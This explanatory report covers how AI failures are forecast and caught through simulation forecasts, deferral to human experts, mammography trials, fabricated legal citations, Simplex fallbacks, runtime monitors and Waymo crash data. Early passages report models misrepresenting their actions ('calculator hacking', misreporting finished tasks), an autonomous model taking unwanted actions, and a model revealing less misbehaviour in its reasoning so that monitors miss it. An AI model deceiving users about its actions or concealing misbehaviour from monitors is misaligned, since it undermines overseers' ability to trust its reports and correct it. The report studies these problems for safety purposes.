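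For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did about as well overall as simply assuming that each fault would be as common as in the previous model. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 faults, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed substantially, but for only three of the nine whose rates stayed nearly the same. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a forecast.

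The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live software. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference.

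Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and tools that keep changing. OpenAI uses another AI model to imitate the tools' responses. It improved the imitation until a judge shown a real run and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time. A judge that could not tell them apart would do so 50% of the time. For Astra, the figure was 42.6%. OpenAI simulated 54,218 coding tasks from its own offices and forecast serious misbehaviour in 0.063% of Astra's runs, or about one in 1,600. It considers this more useful for judging risks inside the company than for predicting what customers will experience.

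Outside testers can't use private conversations, but they can learn a good deal about a chatbot from old public ones, though little about an agent. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the method with about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. On average, the forecasts were within a factor of about three of the real rates. The errors were about 37 times larger for faults related to agents' work, such as misreporting finished tasks, than for other faults.

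### What developers learn after release

Some failures appear only when a system is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. When a limited group of staff began using it, it took some unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the original situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the remainder to be of low severity. Because only a few people had access and OpenAI was watching, it could learn from these failures before customers encountered them.

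OpenAI now also monitors all of Astra's work with tools outside the company. But Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning, so a monitor that relies on that reasoning will miss more of it. The forecasts of misbehaviour have the same weakness, because the graders read the model's reasoning too.

Incidents at one company can lead another to reassess its own models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour from "very low" to "low" after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm from the press and the public, help developers find kinds of failure they had not considered. Developers can't use these collections to tell how common a failure is, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported or how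 often people use the systems without trouble.

Some US states have passed laws requiring developers to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents within 72 hours.

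These laws will provide little information about everyday reliability. California's definition covers events such as a death caused by losing control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The sycophantic GPT-4o update probably would not have qualified, and neither would the Replit agent's deletion of a customer's database. California also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries.

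### Which failures developers can foresee

Developers can now predict common faults in ordinary conversation fairly well if they already know what to look for. OpenAI can usually forecast whether a known fault will appear in 10 or 100 of every 100,000 replies. For rarer faults, the method of Jones and colleagues can roughly estimate how often they will occur if requests after release resemble those in the test. Developers can also find many failures caused by a known change in conditions, such as a new hospital or unreliable tools, by testing under those conditions.

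Developers are much less able to foresee a new kind of failure, especially in agents that work for long periods or in groups. OpenAI's simulation offers some hope, because running it on old conversations would have exposed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it. But this is one fairly common fault, and OpenAI found it in the simulation only after learning of it from real use. Developers still depend on users and early trials to reveal the rarest failures, and harms that nobody has thought to measure. A company can limit the damage by giving a new agent to a small group first and keeping the ability to withdraw it.

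## Whether handing cases to human experts catches the failures

Tests before release miss some failures, so many organisations have people check an AI system's work while it is in use. Checking everything would cancel much of the saving, so a common compromise is deferral, where the system decides most cases itself and passes the doubtful ones to a human expert. Whether this reduces errors depends on both the expert and the system.

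### Two rules for passing on a case

The classic rule for declining a case, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, does not depend on who receives the case. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c, the system should decline whenever its chance of being wrong is greater than c. A hospital that considers a misdiagnosis ten times as bad as taking up a doctor's time would set c at 0.1, and its program would decide only the scans it had at least a 90% chance of getting right.

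Chow's rule treats the expert as a fixed price. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the price with the expert's own chance of being right. Their system passes on a case x when

P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(AI is right | x)

If the expert's time also has a cost, the system subtracts it from the left-hand side.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose a program is 70% sure of its diagnosis from a scan and c is 0.1. Under Chow's rule, the program passes the case to a doctor, because a 30% chance of error is more than 10%. But if doctors get similar scans right only 60% of the time, the program keeps the case under Mozannar and Sontag's rule, because its answer is more likely to be right.

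A system can learn this rule from examples, an approach called learning to defer. The developer adds "pass to the expert" to the program's list of possible answers. Training rewards the program for the right diagnosis and, on examples where the expert was right, also for passing the case on. If e is the expert's chance of being right, a perfectly trained program scores each diagnosis at the probability that it is correct divided by 1 + e, and scores passing the case on at e / (1 + e). For the scan above, the diagnosis scores 0.7 / 1.6 = 0.44 and passing the case on scores 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.38, so the program makes the diagnosis itself.

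Learning to diagnose and to defer at the same time also lets the program specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example in which the cases fall into two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple program trained only to diagnose is fitted to both groups and does badly on each. If it learns both tasks together, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the rest to the expert.

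### What the system must know about the expert

Learning to defer requires a record of the expert's decisions on cases with known answers, whereas Chow's rule requires only a penalty for declining a case. The record reflects any information the expert has that the program lacks, such as what a doctor learned from examining the patient, although the program cannot determine from it why the expert was right.

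Such records are expensive to collect. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025), DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues point out that when a system can choose between several experts, standard training needs every expert's answer to every example. For 10,000 scans and five radiologists, that is 50,000 readings. Their method queries at most one expert per example, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries.

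The best expert for a case may also depend on what extra information the expert receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses both the expert and the information. For example, one fraud investigator might misjudge 20% of cases unaided and 18% with the customer's purchase history, while another misjudges 25% unaided and 10% with the history. If the history takes little money or effort to obtain, the second investigator should get both the case and the history, even though the first is better unaided.

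Experts' accuracy also changes, sometimes within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Among 1,000 healthy women, that means about 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning. A system that learned the radiologists' accuracy from their early readings would pass them too many cases late in the morning.

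Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent results and passes on fewer cases when the expert starts making more mistakes. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer, but the experts were simulated. The system learns about the expert only from cases it passes on, and only once the right answer is known. A missed cancer may not be discovered for months or years, which is far too late for the system to detect that an expert was making more mistakes than usual that morning.

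### Fifty errors in a thousand cases

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Its developer then has it send the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores to human experts, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. The other 20 errors are among the 800 cases the system still decides, which no expert reviews. If the experts get 10% of their 200 cases wrong, they make 20 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 40. If they get 15% wrong, they make 30 errors, and the total stays at 50.

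Handing cases to an expert reduces errors only if the expert misjudges fewer of them than the AI would have, which here is 30 out of 200, or 15%. An expert's overall error rate is a poor guide to this, because the cases passed on are often harder than average. A doctor who misjudges 5% of ordinary cases might misjudge 15% of the harder ones.

The table shows the total number of errors for different experts and different ways of choosing the 200 cases. Without deferral, the total is 50.

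| Experts' error rate | 200 cases chosen at random (10 AI errors) | 200 cases with 30 AI errors | 200 cases with 45 AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| 15% | 70 | 50 | 35 |

If the system hands cases to experts at random, experts who get 10% wrong make the results worse, because the AI would get only 5% of those cases wrong. The quality of the confidence signal therefore matters as much as the experts' skill.

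These figures assume that the experts judge each case independently. If they are in a hurry and accept the AI's answer on half of the 200 cases, they keep about 15 of its 30 errors and make 10 more on the other 100. These 25 or so errors bring the overall total to 45, so their haste halves the benefit.

In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) trained a small model to determine from articles about clinical trials whether a treatment had raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. Passing the model's least confident answers to a general model about eight times as large lowered the estimated accuracy at every deferral rate tested, because the larger model was worse at this task.

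A careful person might still help. The version of the model that Li released got about 7% of the test questions wrong overall. Among the 80% of answers it was most confident about, only 2.6% were wrong. It therefore got about 26% of the remaining 20% wrong, and a reviewer who made fewer errors on those questions would reduce the total.

### Breast cancer screening

Some of the best evidence for sharing work between AI and experts comes from mammography. In 2023 Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, many of them at Google, described a system called CoDoC in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. CoDoC uses another AI system's score for a scan to decide whether to accept that system's result or defer to clinicians. In past cases from a British screening programme, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two radiologists, missed no more cancers, and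 reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the study used past cases, it could not show how radiologists would behave if they received only the scans that CoDoC passed on.

A large Swedish trial called MASAI has since tested a related arrangement on real patients. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, an AI program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program also gave the radiologists advice while they read.

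The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this arrangement or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results for all 105,934 participants.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
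| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In the MASAI breast-screening trial, AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. The trial also showed that AI did not meaningfully increase the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those that the readers missed. These cancers were less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. The AI both decided which scans got a second reader and advised the readers, so the trial can't show how much each role contributed to the gain.

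This kind of sorting is weak for the cancers that people are most likely to miss, because the AI often doesn't flag them either. In the comparison of software versions, the one used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings. Under MASAI's rules, more than half of the cancers that appeared between screenings would have had only one reader. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged at 44.5%.

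A different arrangement keeps the AI from influencing the radiologists' initial readings, though it saves no reading time. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any scan with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This did better than two radiologists alone.

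### When the advice is wrong

People who see the AI's answer may accept it too readily. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides this automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine did not prompt them.

Dratsch and colleagues, whose experiment Sánchez describes, measured the first kind. They had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the right rating.

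| Radiologists' experience | AI suggestion right | AI suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The danger is probably smaller in ordinary screening. Nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers.

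In an eye-tracking study, ten British screening readers looked at 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and its scans were chosen to include many AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But it raises a problem for any system that passes on only some cases, because people may be reassured when they see no warning.

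A randomised trial tested whether 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course in using AI could resist wrong advice from it. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. One group saw the model's ordinary suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically important errors in three of the cases. The group that saw the errors reasoned less accurately. This shows that the course was not enough protection, but as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

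People may be misled as easily by bad advice from other people as by bad advice from AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaces AI advice with a colleague's opinion would therefore not remove the problem if the colleague is wrong as often.

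The harm also depends on how easily a person can check the advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people rely on AI more as its output becomes harder to verify, and explanations of the AI's reasoning don't consistently help. They can increase trust in a wrong answer. A radiologist can recheck a marked spot on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis for a patient with many symptoms may take as much thought as making one.

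Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A program trained to tell these specialists' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot did little better than guessing, which suggests that the specialists didn't simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it can't show whether the specialists would have caught them.

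### Citations that nobody looked up

Human checks on AI work can fail even when the law makes someone clearly responsible for them. A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had tried to check a decision by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT wrongly confirmed that it was.

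Adding reviewers does not necessarily catch more errors. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer in California used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who put its contents into the brief. The court-appointed special master found that nobody at either firm had checked the research before filing. About nine of the 27 citations had errors, and at least two of the decisions did not exist. The special master wrote that the citations had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he tried to look them up. The firms had to pay about $31,000.

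These cases show that making a lawyer responsible for a filing doesn't ensure that anyone checks it. The lawyers had the skill to find the invented citations, and looking up a decision takes minutes. A program could look up every citation in a legal database, but someone would still have to read the real decisions to see whether they support the argument. The cases can't show how often lawyers catch invented citations, because a lawyer who removes one before filing leaves no public record.

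### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

Deferral assumes that the human expert is better than the AI at the cases handed over. That assumption is now in doubt for difficult diagnoses. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, runs several AI agents that work together like a panel of doctors. It starts with a patient's first complaint and chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the results.

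| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Generalist physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians worked individually and could consult reference materials. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the study did not include the specialists or teams who would normally handle the very hard cases. Most of the system's advantage came from the underlying model. OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the very hard cases right.

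Handing cases like these to a generalist could add errors, while handing them to a specialist could reduce them. Suppose MAI-DxO gets 170 of 1,000 very hard cases wrong, and half of those errors are among the 200 cases where its confidence is lowest. It then gets 85 of those 200 wrong (42.5%) and 85 of the other 800. If a generalist takes the 200 and gets 64% wrong, which was the generalists' error rate across the whole study, the total rises from 170 errors to 213 (85 + 128). If a specialist gets only 20% of them wrong, the total falls to 125 (85 + 40).

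A doctor can also use Mozannar and Sontag's rule to decide which cases to pass to an AI system. The cases in Microsoft's study were simulations, and a doctor with a real patient can notice things that nobody has written down, so the study's averages alone aren't enough reason for a generalist to pass nearly every case to the AI. A hospital needs a record of which real cases the AI gets right and the doctor gets wrong, and vice versa. Microsoft plans to collect something close to this with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who agree will use the system alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with their doctors' decisions.

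Doctors may not benefit from a better system if they have to decide when to believe it. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed good suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. Results with newer tools are more mixed. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks.

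The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

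Those experiments predate today's models. In most of them, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Few divided the cases between people and AI in advance, so the experiments are weaker evidence against deferral than against asking a person to approve every answer.

Handing cases to experts can also go from useful to harmful when the AI system improves. In the earlier example, experts with a 10% error rate reduced the total from 50 errors to 40. Suppose a new model makes only 25 errors, 15 of them among the 200 cases it passes on, for an error rate of 7.5% on those cases. The same experts would make 20 errors on them, raising the total from 25 to 30. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to reconsider which cases to pass on, and to whom.

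### Too many cases and too little practice

Review also takes time that organisations may not have. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day and passes on a fifth of them, reviewers receive 2,000. At five minutes each, that is about 167 hours of work, or an eight-hour day for 21 people. A company with only ten reviewers would have to spend less than two and a half minutes on each case or let a backlog grow.

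Most cases reviewers see may be routine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists reading hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Too many false alarms also make the work harder. Only 12% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis program were correct in the Michigan study, so staff had to respond to about eight alerts for each patient who had sepsis. They also saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made it hard to notice how badly the program performed overall. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before anyone tested it independently.

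Experts may also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez cautions that other changes over those months, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the fall. If the loss is real, an expert's record from before the AI was introduced overstates how well they will do on the cases it passes to them.

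AI has clear benefits in the same field, so avoiding it would also have drawbacks. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when an AI system marked possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without it. A hospital could use the AI routinely but schedule some examinations without it, to keep doctors in practice and measure how well they do alone.

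Some decisions can't wait for an expert. A radiologist can read a mammogram the next day, but a blocked artery in the brain does damage within minutes. In a trial at four stroke centres, a program that detected blockages on scans and messaged the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes, with doctors still making the decision. In other settings, even a fast reply is too slow. Remote staff can help a driverless car get round a blocked road, but the car has to brake without waiting for them.

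### Testing the AI and its reviewers together

Because the result depends on both the AI and the people, a company needs to test them as one system. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a method for this called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). A company first states how reliable the whole process has to be. READY then searches for the cheapest oversight policy, a rule for when a person steps in, that meets the target. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that minimises the cost C(π) subject to

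R(π) ≥ Y

where R(π) is the share of cases that end correctly after any human review, and Y is the target. The cost includes both running the agent and paying the reviewers. A company can also add a limit on the worst outcomes.

READY then tests the chosen policy on cases that were not used to choose it, because a policy could look good only by happening to suit the first set. If no available policy meets the target, the agent does not qualify for the job, however well it does on a benchmark.

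Chatrath and colleagues tested the method on 16 AI systems and 750 reviews of patients' records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the relevant blood tests in the record, apply the clinical standard, give a verdict and state its confidence. The oversight policy determined which verdicts were accepted and which went to a clinician.

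| Model | Correct without review | Cases needing review to reach 76% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% |

GPT-5.4 would require 96 more human reviews per 1,000 records than Sonnet 5 because Sonnet 5 has better discrimination. The two models would look the same on a leaderboard.

The target was only about three points above what either model achieved alone, and it would be too low for many medical decisions. Experts still had to review about three or four in every ten cases to reach it. This may be partly because READY requires statistical evidence that a policy meets the target, so the policy has to perform somewhat above it.

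READY also needs a description of how the human reviewers behave. If a company assumes that its clinicians correct every error they see, but they actually accept many wrong verdicts, as Dratsch's radiologists did, the test will overestimate the real system's reliability. A company can try out many policies on saved results when reviewers only accept or correct finished answers. But if a person steps in partway through a job, that changes what the agent does next, so the company has to run or simulate the job again.

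### When passing cases on helps

Deferral helps when the reviewers make fewer errors than the AI on the cases they receive, and the benefit is worth their time. Breast screening comes closest to meeting these conditions. Readers have long experience with the task and can quickly check a marked area. The MASAI trial also tested the AI and readers working together on real patients. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended diagnosis, where an AI system may outperform the doctor who reviews it and a wrong answer can be hard to recognise.

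Organisations can improve their chances of catching failures by having reviewers record an opinion before they see the AI's. Doing this for every case would take too long, but a company could do it for a random sample, including some cases that the AI would normally decide itself. The company could then measure how often reviewers are right when the AI is wrong, and check whether the AI is passing on the right cases. Sánchez suggests that hospitals also track how often clinicians override the AI and how well they perform without it, though nobody has yet tested whether these figures predict harm.

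A law can require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does, but that doesn't guarantee the reviewers are accurate enough. Even perfect reviewers can't correct confident errors that never reach them, like the 20 in the 1,000-case example.

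## Whether fallback mechanisms keep failures from doing harm

A fallback mechanism is a simpler or safer mode that takes over when the main system fails or may be failing. It can keep an error from causing an accident even when no reviewer sees the error in time, though it doesn't make the main system more accurate. It works only if something detects the danger in time and the fallback itself is safe.

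### A capable controller and a simple one

The standard fallback design is the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) describes it as two control systems running in parallel. One performs well but may contain parts that are hard to verify, such as a neural network. The other is simple, conservative and carefully verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

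The main controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Throughout the flight, the system had been comparing the path this single manoeuvre would take with a map of the terrain.

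*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller doesn't need the abilities of the capable one. The F-16's system, for example, can't fly a mission. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller, and they don't have to repeat that work when the main controller changes. This is a large advantage for AI, because a new model can fail in different situations from the old one.

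### A boundary, enough time and somewhere safe to go

A Simplex design needs a boundary that the monitor can detect. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed, but no controller can save it. If the car's speed is v and its strongest braking is a, it can still stop as long as its distance d from the wall satisfies

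d ≥ v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (67 miles an hour) and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch to the fallback before only 75 metres remain, so it adds a margin to that distance.

The margin depends on how often the monitor checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of calculating it by multiplying the time between checks by the fastest rate at which the situation can change. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel 3 metres between checks, so the monitor should switch at 78 metres or more.

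The car's sensors also have to detect the wall in time. If their range is only 60 metres, the car can't rely on its brakes above about 60 miles an hour, however good the fallback is. The capable controller would have to drive more slowly than it otherwise could.

Finally, the simple controller needs a safe state to reach. A car can park and a drone can land. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, but it can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit.

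Under these conditions, the capable controller can operate only in the region where engineers have certified the simple controller, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. A very cautious fallback can therefore leave much of the capable controller's ability unused. They try to enlarge the region by choosing between several simple controllers as conditions change.

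*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes another variant, which checks the backup's behaviour while the system runs, so the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16s occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

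### Nine real alarms in 209

For most AI systems, the runtime monitor, a separate check that watches the system while it works, has to estimate whether something is going wrong because it can't calculate the boundary from speed and distance. Its estimates will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a system does 10,000 jobs and fails at ten of them, and its monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good jobs. The monitor catches nine failures and misses one. It also flags about 200 of the 9,990 good jobs, so nine of its roughly 209 alarms are real.

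The same monitor looks much better on a worse system.

| Failures in 10,000 jobs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% | 100 |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% | 1 |

As a system becomes more reliable, its failures become rarer, but its monitor raises false alarms almost as often. People may then be tempted to switch the monitor off just as the system becomes good enough for serious work. Hobbs and colleagues report that during development of the F-16's collision avoidance system, one pilot said a single false activation would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked avoiding harm and avoiding interference above preventing collisions. They let it act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained for a recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled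 up.

Whether 209 alarms are too many depends on how much trouble each one causes. If an alarm means a five-minute check by a clerk, the company uses about two hours of staff time for each failure it catches. Two hours of wages is cheap if a failure costs thousands of dollars. The choice is easier with lift doors. Engineers accept many false alarms there because reopening the doors for nobody takes a few seconds, while closing them on a person can cause injury.

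An automatic fallback saves the clerk's time but can itself cause accidents. Suppose each activation has a chance q of doing as much harm as one of the original failures. The expected number of harmful events is then 1 + 209q, compared with ten without the monitor. If q is 1%, that is about three. If q is above about 4%, the fallback does more harm than it prevents, and most of the harm it does is on jobs that were going well.

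### Where a driverless car can stop

Driverless taxis are the fullest public test of fallback mechanisms because they drive among other people with nobody at the wheel to take over. The largest operator in the United States is Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. If something goes wrong, its cars have to reach a safe state on their own, usually by stopping.

Self-driving cars can also request human help. Waymo says its cars can contact a person for more information in difficult or uncommon situations. The person helps the car interpret its surroundings, while the car does the driving. This works only if the software detects that it needs help and the car can wait for an answer.

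A third protection is to limit where the cars may drive. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the areas. According to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, Waymo's driving in Southern California was mostly limited to the city of Los Angeles until November 2025, when the DMV opened nearly all of the region to it. Such limits keep a car away from conditions it can't handle, but the car still needs a way to respond when it reaches the edge of its permitted area.

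Stopping can be a dangerous fallback for a self-driving car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a car that a routing error sent onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025, although Waymo had not cleared it for freeways. The car stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it in the next two minutes. A fifth hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Miami, a rider reported that another Waymo reached the edge of its permitted area and blocked a freeway ramp for 45 minutes.

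No fixed rule about stopping suits every emergency. In 2023 a driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor. The Cruise car stopped and should have stayed still, but it pulled over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. In 2025 a Waymo in Arizona ran over the foot of a teenager who had stepped out of it while it was moving. The car should have moved off his foot, but it stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it.

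A whole fleet can also stop at once. In April 2026, driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go shut down across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. A fallback that is safe when one car stops may be unsafe when hundreds stop together, because they can block a city.

### Waymo's record on city streets

Despite such incidents, Waymo's cars have crashed far less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo's figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026.

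| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes, and Waymo had about 180. The figures include crashes that other people caused. Waymo's result reflects the combined effect of its driving software, emergency stops, remote staff and geographical limits, so the comparison can't show how much the fallbacks contributed.

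Waymo bases its figures for human drivers on police reports and traffic counts from the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, according to a federal estimate, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag figures, which are not adjusted this way, show an 82% reduction.

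The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says nobody has reliable mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. The record therefore shows that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driving they might replace, but not that they are 82% safer than a careful driver.

### What outside researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), which covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. But only 64 crashes qualified, and the results varied by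 city. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of that study. The study does not cover freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash.

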